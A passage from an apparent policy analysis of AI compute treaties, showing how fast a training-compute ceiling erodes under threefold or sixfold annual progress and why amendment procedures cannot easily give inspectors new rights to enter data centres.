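| Four-year negotiation | 4 years | 81 | 1,296 |

The last pair of figures assumes that progress continues at one rate for four years. Nobody knows whether it would, and a treaty that limited large training runs might slow it down. But the figures show why states could not treat a compute ceiling like an ordinary treaty text. To keep the ceiling as strict as it was at the start, they would have to cut it to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in one case and 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

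The difference between 30 days and a year is much smaller. If states began with a tenfold margin and restored it at each annual review, the margin would cover a year of threefold or sixfold progress. It would also cover the 14 months of a Montreal adjustment, though only barely at the sixfold rate. An emergency power would then matter mainly for sudden jumps, or if progress were faster than sixfold a year, as it is in Epoch AI's best guess.

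### Why a new access right is different

After four years of threefold annual progress, a dozen H100s could complete in a month the training run that once needed 1,000. Both drafts exempt clusters of that size from declaration. With sixfold annual progress, a single H100 could complete the run in about 22 days. Even if states lowered the ceiling to match by any of the procedures above, inspectors would still have no right to enter the building where the chips were.

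None of those procedures would easily give inspectors a right of entry. A Montreal-style majority could declare that China must admit inspectors, but China would still have to let them in. Tacit acceptance and declared differences would exempt any government that objected, and that government's country might be the only one inspectors needed to visit. The European Commission can change its threshold quickly because it already has legal powers over the companies concerned.

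Temporary changes are particularly unsuitable for rights of entry, because inspectors still know what they saw after the right lapses. Companies subject to an emergency threshold can resume their work when it lapses, having lost a month. A government that would accept a 30-day trial of a new threshold might therefore refuse even a one-day trial of access to an intelligence agency's data centre.

States could try to solve this by tying inspectors' access to the formula for the ceiling. If the limit for exempt clusters fell threefold a year along with the ceiling, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than a single chip in the third year. By signing, governments would agree to let inspectors visit almost anyone who owned a powerful AI chip, and later the owners of ordinary computers. MIRI doubts that monitoring consumer computers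 is possible and considers it morally undesirable anyway, which is one of its reasons for proposing to restrict research instead.

The number of sites would also make such a right hard to use. The IAEA's members took almost six years to agree on the text that widened its access, and it monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Epoch AI already counts more than 20 million frontier AI chips, each of which could eventually be a separate site.
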